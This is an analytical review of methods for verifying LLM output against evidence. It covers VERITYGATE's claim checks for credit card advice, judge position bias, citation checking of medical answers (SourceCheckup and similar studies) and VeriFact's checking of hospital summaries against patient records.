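If a claim fails any check, the user never sees it. The checks don't use a language model, so the same claim and graph always give the same result, and checking 14 claims takes about 9 microseconds.

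Gupta traces two claims, simplified from real output, through the checks. In one, the model generated a claim that the us-bank-altitude-go card earns $1031.00, with credits of $0.00 and a fee of $0.00, for a net $1031.00. It labelled the claim a fee justification and declared the card's name, the number 1031.00 and the evidence item `ev_5`. The claim passed because that item exists and is a fee break-even, and the name and number are allowed. The declared numbers in the trace don't include the two zeros, so no check tested whether the card has no fee.

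In the other trace, the model wrote that citi-strata-elite beats amex-gold on dining by $691.60. It cited a category winner that exists, and 691.60 is an allowed number, but amex-gold was not on the list of names, so VERITYGATE rejected the claim with an error message naming the card. The claim may still be true, because the 691.60 came from the optimiser's output and category winners can include a runner-up, as `ev_2` does with amex-gold. If the list leaves out runners-up, the name check will reject accurate comparisons.

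### What the rejection rates measure

Gupta combined 50 spending profiles with three goals, such as maximising cashback, to make 150 cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each explained every case twice, once with the full evidence and once with only the goal, the chosen cards and a few totals. The last four columns give results before and after one repair pass.

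| Model | Evidence given? | Claims passing, before | After | Passing claims per answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | yes | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 26.1% | 25.6% | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 21.6% | 22.0% | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 43.2% | 41.6% | 2.36 | 2.21 |

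When the models were given the evidence, the checks rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Sonnet's before repair. Gupta warns against reading these rejection rates as the share of claims that the models made up. Nearly all of Sonnet's rejections, 985 of them, came from the evidence-type check. Across its 150 answers, Sonnet cited only one evidence ID that did not exist and declared no disallowed names or numbers.

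After repair, the evidence-type check accounted for 97.0% of GPT-4o-mini's failing claims, 98.7% of Llama's and all 841 of Sonnet's. An appendix suggests a likely reason: the original prompt showed the type of each piece of evidence but did not say which types each kind of claim requires. In a small rerun that recorded citations, 138 of the 139 claims that failed this check had cited something. Of 40 rejected fee justifications, 25 cited a category winner, an understandable choice when explaining why a card is worth its fee. The first-round rates therefore largely measure how well a model follows a rule that the prompt did not state.

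The failures after repair are harder to excuse, because the error messages did state the rules. But the published outline of the repair prompt contains only the original prompt and up to ten error messages, not the rejected claims, and the sample messages don't identify which claim they refer to. If the real prompt was the same, the models were writing a new list with only the error messages to show what was wrong with the old one. Gupta does not report the obvious experiment of putting the rules in the first prompt.

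Gupta suggests constrained decoding as the next step, so that a model could cite only the right type of evidence for each claim. This would remove the failures, but perhaps in the same way that a required `egfr` field removes missing values. A model forced to cite a category winner will cite one, whether or not it is relevant to the claim. The check he describes doesn't test relevance either, so a comparison about travel could pass by citing the winner for dining.

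Human raters mostly agreed with the evidence-type rule. Three raters reviewed 25 claims that had failed the check, without being shown the required evidence type. For 22 of the claims, at least two raters found the cited evidence inadequate. One rater was more lenient and accepted final money totals as support for a comparison, which is also a defensible standard. The sample included only rejected claims, so it provides no evidence about the claims that passed.

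In the rows without evidence, 43.2% of Sonnet's claims passed even though it hadn't seen the evidence graph and had no evidence IDs to cite. After repair, the only setting for which Gupta gives this count, none of its claims failed for citing an ID that didn't exist. Two of the six claim types have no evidence rule, so most of the claims that passed presumably belonged to those types and cited nothing. The model also picks the type, so it could get a comparison past the check by labelling it an allocation. A pass from VERITYGATE therefore doesn't show that the model used the evidence.

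### True claims rejected, false claims passed

To test the other three checks, Gupta asked three raters whether each of 25 claims used only names and numbers from the evidence. VERITYGATE had passed 10 of these claims and rejected 15. On the 24 claims with a majority verdict, VERITYGATE agreed with the raters 50% of the time, about what chance would produce. The sample is small, and Gupta chose it to contain many rejections, but the disagreements follow a pattern.

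VERITYGATE rejected four claims that all three raters accepted, mostly because of trailing zeros in the numbers. One sentence gave $2400.00 for one card and $6000.00 for another, exactly as in the evidence, but VERITYGATE rejected it because the model had declared the second number as 6000.0 in a field that the user never sees.

This is easy to fix by converting both strings to numbers before comparing them, though a developer still has to decide how close is close enough. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a proposal from the World Bank for displaying statistics, makes that decision an explicit policy. The policy can demand exact equality, accept rounding, accept other units such as thousands, or allow a margin if the text includes a word like "about". Drug doses might need exact equality, while growth rates can tolerate rounding to one decimal. Solatorio defines a rounded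 match between the displayed value $\hat{v}$ and the reference value $v^*$ as:

$$\text{round}_d(\hat{v}) = \text{round}_d(v^*)$$

where $d$ is the number of decimals. If the Philippine economy grew by 5.7% and the policy allows whole-number rounding, a text can say 6%. But the formula rounds both sides, so it would also verify 6.4%, which is simply wrong. A safer rule rounds only the reference value and requires the displayed one to equal the result.

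The raters also unanimously rejected one claim that VERITYGATE had passed. The claim's sentence mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the list of names, but the model had left its declarations empty, so the name and number checks had nothing to check and passed automatically. That phrase was probably harmless, but a sentence stating that an expensive card has no annual fee would pass too if the model declared nothing and used a claim type without an evidence rule.

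Code could scan each sentence for digits and known card names and reject any that the model hadn't declared. Solatorio's design similarly treats numbers as unverified by default. The model tags each number with the fact it comes from, and the display marks the number as verified only if the tag checks out. An untagged number can still appear, but without the mark. Neither would catch a claim such as "no annual fee", because it contains no digits.

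A third gap affects numbers that the model declares correctly, because the number check accepts any number from anywhere in the graph. With the evidence in the first table, a model could swap the two figures and write that chase-sapphire-preferred has a fee of $1267.00 and breaks even at $95.00. If it declared the right card, both numbers and `ev_3`, the claim would pass all four checks.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of gap matters in research papers where AI agents reported their own experiments. People traced 256 numerical claims back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of these misattributed numbers. The percentages won't carry over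 to credit cards, because an agent's files can hold thousands of values and VERITYGATE's list holds only about a hundred. The same weakness will still be present, though, because a misattributed number is by definition in the evidence.

Their own checker also looks at the words around a number. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper, then scores how many words the entry's label shares with the sentence or table cell. A high score could be luck, so it repeats the search with ten decoys, which are the same claim with the last digits changed slightly. The claim's p-value is:

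$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of decoys}}$$

If the real number beats all ten decoys, $p$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. The checker certifies a claim if $p$ is at most 0.1 and the score is high enough. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the agent's files had 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`, so the checker certified it. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. The checker did not certify it, and the human annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

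Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims that the checker certified, but it certified only 23% of all claims. They could also trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in the other, so a system that deleted every uncertified number would mostly delete traceable ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending uncertified claims to a person instead. They also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as the verifier, with the same evidence. It recovered more of the traceable claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

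Every fact in a credit card adviser's graph already has labelled fields, so the adviser doesn't need to guess from word overlap. VERITYGATE could require each number to come from an item that the claim cites. That would stop a model from presenting the $1,200.00 of dining spending as an annual fee, but the swap inside `ev_3` would still pass. To prevent the swap, the model could write a placeholder such as `{ev_3.fee}`, and the software could insert 95.00. Even then, the model could put the placeholder in a sentence about the wrong card.

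### Repair, and the reward for saying less

After a repair pass, VERITYGATE keeps whichever of the model's two lists has fewer failing claims. For each model, Gupta reports the survival rate (the share of claims that pass) and the number of passing claims per answer.

Sonnet's results show why both are necessary. Repair raised its survival rate from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the average number of passing claims per answer fell from 7.15 to 6.67. The rate rose because failing claims fell proportionally more, from about 6.6 to 5.6 per answer. Users never see failing claims, so they would notice only a slightly shorter explanation. Llama did worse, losing 0.71 passing claims per answer with no clear change in survival. Only GPT-4o-mini had a large gain in survival, from 19.7% to 28.0%, and its gain of 0.14 passing claims per answer was too small to distinguish from chance. Gupta tried a second repair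 pass only on Sonnet, and it made no clear difference.

Gupta attributes the shorter answers to capable models dropping claims they can't substantiate. That may be part of the reason, but many of the dropped claims would have passed. His rule for choosing between the two lists also favours shorter ones. It ranks a list with one passing claim and no failures above a list with ten passing claims and one failure, although the second would inform the user much better.

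The survival rate can also mislead when no claims are repaired. GPT-4o-mini had a higher rate without the evidence (26.1%) than with it (19.7%) because it wrote fewer claims and had less to get wrong, but it also gave users fewer claims that passed. The rate also leaves out malformed claims, which Gupta's software skipped without counting. After repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations that had access to the evidence contained no passing claim, so about a quarter of those recommendations would have reached users with no reasons. Gupta suggests using a fixed template in such cases. He did not test whether a template would have done better in all of them, which seems quite possible when the facts are already in labelled fields.

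Repair has the same tension when the evidence is ordinary prose. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 916 answers written from source documents, all of which a trained detector had flagged as containing unsupported content. A language model scored each claim for support. The researchers then compared deleting the low-scoring claims, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them. Three language models, including the one that had scored the claims, judged the answers. These are the results according to the Llama judge, which came from a different model family than the claim checker:

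| Repair | Answers still judged to have unsupported content | Text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 100% |
| Delete | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Rewrite | 70.5% | 80.1% |

Replacing claims with source text fell between the two, at 69.1%. The order of the methods is more trustworthy than any one percentage, because all three judges agreed on the order but differed widely on the amounts. The Gemma judge still found unsupported content in 97.7% of the rewritten answers.

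One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both details, while the rewrite kept the prison term. In another answer, the replacement method swapped a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere for a complaint about its menu, and this swap counted as text kept.

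Much of the deleted text was fine. Of the 2,584 flagged claims that the researchers could compare with human annotations, the annotators had marked only 40.1% as unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers in which the annotators had found nothing wrong. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a repair system can score as well as its developers like on a hallucination measure if it deletes enough text.

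Software can sometimes repair the recommendation directly. *BIASMIX-FINANCE*, by Kukreja, Abraar and colleagues, describes a program that checks investment portfolios proposed by a language model against limits on risk, fees and concentration. If a portfolio breaks a limit, the program replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies them all, without asking the model again. This works because a portfolio is a list of percentages, so the program can calculate the nearest permitted one. The same method can't correct a false sentence, because there is no nearest true sentence to calculate. Any explanation written for the original portfolio would also need replacing, since it would describe investments the client isn't getting.

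### When the first answer wins

Gupta also had GPT-4o compare VERITYGATE's explanations with ones that models had written without the evidence. For each of 150 pairs, GPT-4o chose the more useful explanation, then chose again with the order swapped. It picked the explanation shown first in 83% of the 300 calls and changed its choice in 66% of the pairs.

Whenever swapping the order of the explanations changed the verdict, the judge had chosen the first one both times. Gupta doesn't state this, but it follows from the figures. There were no ties, so each of the 51 pairs with a consistent verdict contributed one vote for the first position. The first position received 83% of the 300 votes, or 249, so the other 198 must have come from the 99 inconsistent pairs, at two votes each.

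In the consistent pairs, the judge mostly preferred the explanations written without the evidence. It was comparing ordinary prose with the sentences left after filtering, some of them as stilted as the us-bank-altitude-go example, so its preference is reasonable as a judgment of the writing. But the judge had no access to the evidence, so its preference doesn't measure accuracy.

The 83% shouldn't be taken as typical of LLM judges, or even of GPT-4o. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on a standard set of chatbot answers and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap for GPT-4o was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 33 in Gupta's test. Across all the judges, it ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

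Even the direction of the position bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same model favoured the second position in 273 of the 329 pairs where the order affected its verdict. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

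Repeating a comparison in the same order won't expose a judge's position bias. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly consistent across repeated runs but strongly biased by position. Swapping the order does expose the bias, though it requires a second call. A system that uses a judge to choose between an original explanation and a repaired one could accept a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and send the other pairs to a person. On Gupta's figures, two thirds of the pairs would go to a person.

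### Checking the facts before the model writes

*Behavioral Intelligence Platforms* (Patra and Vadgave, 2026) describes a design that checks the facts before the model writes, whereas VERITYGATE checks the model's text afterwards. Patra and Vadgave's company, Journium, analyses how people use software products. For each finding, ordinary code assembles a *fact bundle*, a short document with the relevant statistics, and tests whether the statistics are consistent with one another. Only bundles that pass go to the model, which is instructed to write a short text, copy every number exactly and make no claim that isn't in the bundle.

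In their example, 58% of users who import data convert, for instance by becoming paying customers, compared with 3% of those who don't. The bundle also lists the *lift*, the first rate divided by the second, as 19.88, but 0.58 divided by 0.03 is 19.33. The difference is only due to rounding, but a validator that recomputed the lift from the displayed rates and required an exact match would block a correct bundle, for much the same reason that VERITYGATE rejected 6000.0.

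The system stores the finished text with a pointer to its fact bundle and the settings used to generate it. If someone later finds that the 3% was wrong, they can search for every text that relied on it. VERITYGATE's evidence graph has a SHA-256 digest that could serve the same purpose. The digest is a short code computed from the graph's contents, and it changes if any value changes. A stored explanation could include the digest and the IDs it cites. If the company also keeps the graph, a reader or another model could then look up the optimiser's figures instead of treating the explanation as evidence.

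The output needs checking even when the inputs have been checked, because a model can still miscopy a number from a sound bundle. Patra and Vadgave propose measuring how often this happens by extracting claims from the text and comparing them with the bundle, but they present worked examples and no results from a deployed system. The evidence for VERITYGATE is stronger because Gupta ran it on real model output. However, it comes from a single-author preprint that covers one kind of advice, and nobody has yet shown that the four checks work as well in medicine or lending.

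Patra and Vadgave's instructions also require the model to end with a concrete recommendation. The example bundle contains conversion rates, a sample size and a confidence label, but nothing about what the company should do. The pointer stored with the text leads to evidence for the statistics but not for the recommendation, which the model adds itself.

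## Checking citations in medical answers: SourceCheckup

VERITYGATE could look up every cited ID because an optimiser had produced the evidence as labelled data. Medical chatbots usually cite web pages and journal articles, which other people wrote for other purposes. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual paper on health misinformation, Peng and Feng (2026) separate three questions about such a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for this user and what they intend to do.

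Suppose a chatbot states that doctors can raise the metformin dose in steps of 500 mg and cites the American label's passage on adult dosage. The passage supports the statement, but a patient with an eGFR of 27 should not take the drug at all. A validator that only compares the statement with the passage will still accept the statement.

### Looking up the reference

When a model answers without searching, it generates the references along with the rest of the text. References follow a fixed format, so a generated one looks right whether or not the paper exists.

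Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, measured how often LLMs cite papers that don't exist. They chose ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, strokes and similar emergencies. In March 2026 they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten recent papers on each topic, with search switched off, and told them not to fabricate anything. Two specialists then looked for all 300 references in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and through three other services. Of these references, 85 (28.3%) were entirely made up. The rate of made-up references was 8% for DeepSeek, 27% for GPT and 50% for Grok. Another 80 references contained errors, ranging from a typo to the wrong journal.

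Most papers have a DOI or a PubMed ID, which software can look up. Of the 85 invented references, 46 had no identifier and 36 had a wrong or broken one. A validator that required a correct identifier would have rejected these 82, but also at least 19 of the 135 fully accurate references, because those 19 had no identifier. The study coded the other three invented references' identifiers as correct, which was supposed to mean that they led to a paper with the cited title and authors, but then the references would not be invented. Perhaps the identifiers led to real but different papers. If so, software has to compare the title and authors as well as test whether the link opens.

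The citation format also affects how much an existence check can catch. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions using seven citation formats. When the models wrote full references in the usual academic styles, PubMed's matching tool found between 44.6% and 83.3% of them, depending on the style and the model. When the models cited bare PubMed IDs, every ID led to an article, but 85.7% of GPT-5's claims had no support in the cited article. One claim about emollients (moisturisers) cited an article on laparoscopic imaging. PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so almost any number of the right length belongs to an article, and checking that the ID exists will rarely catch a wrong citation.

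Slack, the workplace messaging service, checks whether the files, messages, people and channels that its assistant, Slackbot, refers to actually exist. If one doesn't, the software replaces the reference with a tag such as "Link not found". This check is easier for Slack than for a hospital because Slack has a full list of each customer's files, channels and users, while nobody has a full list of medical sources. A good patient leaflet, for example, may not be in PubMed. Slack leaves the rest of the response in place but advises users who see a tag to review the whole response carefully. The check doesn't catch a link to a real message that is about something else.

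When nobody checks references, fake ones can end up in court filings. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, covers court decisions about filings with AI-invented material, typically fake citations. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to the company Vaquill. The list can only include filings in which someone noticed the invented material. The number of new cases may have peaked, since *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that it fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

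The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case that amounted to a repair pass without a second check. A law clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotes that either weren't in the cited rulings or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

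Checking that each case exists would not have been enough there, and often isn't. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 such errors by the company LawDistrict. Of these, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Finding the last two kinds requires reading the ruling.

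### How SourceCheckup tests support

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to do this kind of reading automatically, and they describe it in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Four of the researchers explain the steps of an earlier version in *Generating Medical Errors* (Stanford HAI, 2024).

The pipeline generates medical questions from three kinds of text: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. It puts each question to the model under test and collects the answer and the web addresses cited. It then splits the answer into statements, and GPT-4 judges whether the cited pages support each one. The results go into three measures:

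- the share of cited addresses that return a valid page
- the share of statements that at least one source in the same answer supports
- the share of answers in which every statement has such support.

SourceCheckup counts a statement as supported if any page cited in the response supports it, even if the model attached that page to a different sentence. A reader who follows the citation beside a supported statement may therefore find nothing relevant.

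The 2025 paper tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. In the 2024 version, four of the five models invented a significant share of their web addresses. The fifth searched the web first, which eliminated the problem, but up to 30% of its statements still had no support in the pages it cited.

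The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If every statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time ($0.7^5$), but slightly more than half of the answers were fully supported. Unless many answers were very short, some must have had no unsupported statements while others had several. One unsupported statement is therefore a reason to check the rest of the answer more closely, as Slack also advises.

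In one answer from the 2024 version, GPT-4 with search stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but the cited source concluded the opposite. In another, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but cited a source that covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send it in both directions. The dose may well be right, but that source doesn't support it.

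Answers to questions based on Reddit posts did worst, with only 30% of those from GPT-4 with search fully supported. These questions often lacked a clear answer and drew on several areas of medicine, which makes them harder to source. They also most resemble the questions of patients who have no doctor at hand to notice a bad citation.

To validate GPT-4 as the judge, doctors reviewed hundreds of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is more accurate than a doctor, because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one doctor's opinion. Suppose three doctors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 82% of statements. A judge that is right only 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are also independent, will agree with their majority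 verdict on 83%.

### Real quotes that leave something out

The models in Wu and colleagues' study are now old. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 mostly newer models on a stricter task in *Verifiable by Construction*. Each model received sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had to attach a short word-for-word quote to every clinical claim in its answer. GPT-4o-mini had written the 222 questions from the same guidelines, so the guidelines should have contained the answers.

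Code searched the cited section for each quote, allowing for small differences such as capital letters. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then received the question, the claim and its quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported every point of the claim. If they supported only part of it because the claim contained extra details, the judge looked for the missing evidence in the sections the model had read. The table gives percentages of each model's claims.

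| Model | Has a real quote | Quotes support it fully | Quotes or other text in the sections support it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most of the models now rarely invent quotes, at least when the text is in the prompt. Nearly all of Opus 5's claims had a real quote, but the quotes fully supported only slightly more than a third of the claims and partially supported most of the rest. Across all 14 models, quotes contradicted just two of about 7,000 quoted claims outright.

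In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure). The quote covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. Most of the shortfalls were unsupported additions like this. Less often, a claim overstated its quote, for example by changing "should" to "must" or by extending advice about patients with diabetes to everyone. Overstated claims are probably harder for a hurried reader to catch, because the claim and the quote are about the same thing.

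The low scores are partly due to the original prompt, which requested a short quote but did not require it to cover every point. When Zhang and colleagues added that requirement, most models improved somewhat, though a gap remained. Claim length also matters because longer claims have more details to support, but both of the larger Claude models scored below GPT-5.4 even on claims of similar length.

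Zhang and colleagues also compared the judge with people, and more fairly. Two people labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.85 with each other, and the judge scored 0.86 with one and 0.81 with the other. Across the full set of claims, however, agreement between DeepSeek and an alternative judge, Grok 4.3, was only 0.65, so the exact percentages in the table depend quite a lot on the choice of judge.

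Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1, their small model for checking citations, on about 57,000 cited statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. It flagged about 5% as contradicted by the cited article. Two reviewers examined 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed the contradiction in 32. If that sample is typical, the cited article contradicts between 1% and 2% of the statements, not counting any contradictions the model missed. One guideline stated that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit. If an LLM repeated this mistake and cited the guideline, its answer would pass a check that only compares the claim with the cited source.

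Med-V1 saw only titles and abstracts, so for some of the 68 unconfirmed flags, the evidence could have been in the full text. The same limitation applies to the 85.7% figure for GPT-5's PubMed IDs, though the lack of full text doesn't explain a citation to an article on laparoscopic imaging.

### What the model relied on

A citation can support a statement without being the source the model used to write it. For example, one model might read the metformin label and summarise the dosage passage, while another writes the same sentence from what it learned in training, then searches for a page that agrees and cites the same label. A support check receives only the sentence and the citation, which are identical in both cases, so it gives the same verdict.

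*Trust, truth and transparency* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, 2026) describes its study of 1,249 references from nine chatbots as an evaluation of the sources the systems rely on. But four of the chatbots cited nothing until the researchers asked for references. ChatGPT-5 gave none when the question didn't ask for them and about 12 per answer when it did. A list produced only on request is weak evidence of what the chatbot based its original answers on.

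When a model cites a nonexistent paper for a correct answer, the answer must have come from somewhere else. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 reached expert-level accuracy on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including references for correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues interpret their recovery results as a sign that the models drew many claims from the guidelines but quoted too little of them. That is plausible, but Opus 5 could also have known from training when to start aspirin, and the guideline would contain the sentence whether or not the model had used it.

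Testing whether a model relied on a source requires changing the source. A developer could change 12 weeks to 16 in a copy of the guideline, give the model that copy, and ask the question again several times, because outputs vary. If the answer stays at 12, the model probably wasn't using the passage. Logging the retrieved pages is easier, but it shows only what the model had available.

When a validator decides whether to show a sentence to a doctor, support usually matters more than reliance, because a well-supported sentence is usable however the model arrived at it. Reliance matters more when a source turns out to be wrong. If a journal retracts a paper, a clinic can search its stored advice for citations of that paper, but the search will miss advice that a model based on the paper without citing it.

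### True statements and late advice

Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, tested fact-checking on an invented patient, a 23-year-old who takes capsules for acne and thinks she might be pregnant. The capsules are isotretinoin, which can seriously harm a fetus, but her first message didn't name them. When the researchers asked two models what else a medical expert would want to know, GPT-4o asked for details of the acne medicine, but OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, did not.

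Once the patient had named the drug, GPT-4o wrote an answer. Both models and three pharmacists then checked it. The pharmacists identified 16 claims and rated 13 true and three mostly true. Each model identified 13 claims and rated them all true. The paper reports 86% agreement, but it is unclear how this was calculated from lists of different lengths. On a separate set of 20 statements about medicines, half of them false, GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists every time and OpenBioLLM-70B disagreed once. The tests date from September 2024 and January 2025, and today's models would probably do at least as well.

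Even so, the pharmacists weren't satisfied with the answer. They wanted the patient to stop isotretinoin immediately, without waiting for a pregnancy test or an appointment. GPT-4o first advised stopping after a positive test, and recommended stopping at once only in its conclusion. When a separate prompt asked it to find inconsistencies, GPT-4o missed this one and suggested improvements such as more sensitive pregnancy tests. The pharmacists also thought the answer understated the importance of folic acid.

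A citation could support the advice to stop the drug after a positive test, since a pregnant patient should not take it. But this patient might take it for several more days while she waits for a result. Catching that problem requires checking when she should stop, and neither of the two checking prompts included that check.

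## Checking a hospital summary against the patient's record: VeriFact

VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues at Stanford first described in January 2025, checks a model's summary of a hospital stay against the patient's own notes before the summary enters the permanent record. There may be dozens of these notes. SourceCheckup, by contrast, compares an answer with public web pages.

Hospital doctors already use language models for this kind of writing. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a month-long pilot of an assistant inside a European university hospital's live record system. The 28 doctors mostly used it to summarise, find information and draft notes.

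Checking the output by hand is either quick and rough or very slow. Doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described rereading the output, relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling, and asking the model further questions. In VeriFact's test, clinicians compared statements with the notes one at a time, taking about 2.4 minutes per judgement. A typical LLM-written summary contained 28 simple claims, so checking a whole summary this way would take over an hour.

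### From a summary to a list of verdicts

VeriFact was tested on the Brief Hospital Course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The software splits this text into chunks of at most about 100 words. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then rewrites each chunk as *atomic claims*, simple sentences that each make one assertion.

One patient in the paper is a 77-year-old man with acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. VeriFact split his six-sentence LLM-written summary into 30 claims. For example, it split "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated" into one claim about vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and another about the breathing tube.

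The same model splits all the patient's notes in the same way, and a database stores the resulting statements as facts. For each claim, VeriFact then looks for relevant facts. In its most elaborate version, it runs one search by meaning and another by shared words, merges the results and drops exact duplicates. A further model reads the claim next to each remaining fact and ranks the facts by relevance. Up to 50 of them go to the judge, which is Llama 3.1 70B again, and it picks one of three verdicts:

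- *Supported*: the facts fully support the claim.
- *Not Supported*: the facts address the claim but contradict it or support only part of it.
- *Not Addressed*: the facts do not mention it.

A doctor might respond differently to the two negative verdicts, because a Not Addressed claim may be new information that belongs in the record. For the man with cholangitis, VeriFact marked 27 claims as Supported and flagged these three:

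| Claim | What the retrieved facts contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He had a history of cardiomyopathy (heart muscle disease) | Other heart problems, but no cardiomyopathy | Not Supported |
| Doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock | Staff intubated him for procedures and removed the tube soon afterwards | Not Supported |
| He arrived with vomiting | No mention of vomiting | Not Addressed |

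The intubation error is probably the most serious. The main procedure was an ERCP, in which doctors pass a camera down the throat to reach the bile ducts. A doctor who later read the summary would think that the infection had left the patient unable to breathe on his own.

The retrieved facts did not mention cardiomyopathy or vomiting, yet the two claims got different verdicts. Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact often differed from clinicians on whether a claim was Not Supported or Not Addressed, and that it tended to assign Not Supported. When it evaluated whole sentences from LLM-written summaries, it never assigned Not Addressed. A hospital that doesn't need the distinction would do better to merge the two labels.

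VeriFact also scored this summary 90% Supported. The paper suggests that software could use such scores to accept a draft or send it back for revision before a clinician sees it. But the score depends on how the summary is divided. The three flagged claims come from two of the six sentences, so checking whole sentences would give 67% with the same findings. The score also weights the reason for intubation and the vomiting equally. A list of flagged claims is much more useful to a doctor than either percentage.

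### 92.7% against 88.5%

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on summaries for 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one summary written by a clinician and another that Llama wrote from the notes. The researchers split both into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements.

Twenty-five clinicians, all co-authors, spent a total of 1,618 hours labelling the statements. Three clinicians judged each statement without knowing whether a person or a model had written the summary. The majority vote became the reference label, and other doctors settled the 478 cases in which all three chose different labels.

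The abstract suggests that VeriFact "exceeds the average clinician's ability" to check text against a record, but it compares figures for different units of text. VeriFact's best agreement with the reference labels, 92.7%, is for sentences, while the clinicians' best agreement with one another, 88.5%, is for atomic claims. The table compares VeriFact with the clinicians separately for each unit.

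| Summary written by | Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| LLM | sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Human | atomic claims | 73.3% | about 65% |
| Human | sentences | 66.6% | about 67% |

VeriFact is well ahead only on sentences from LLM-written summaries. On atomic claims from human-written ones, it is clearly behind.

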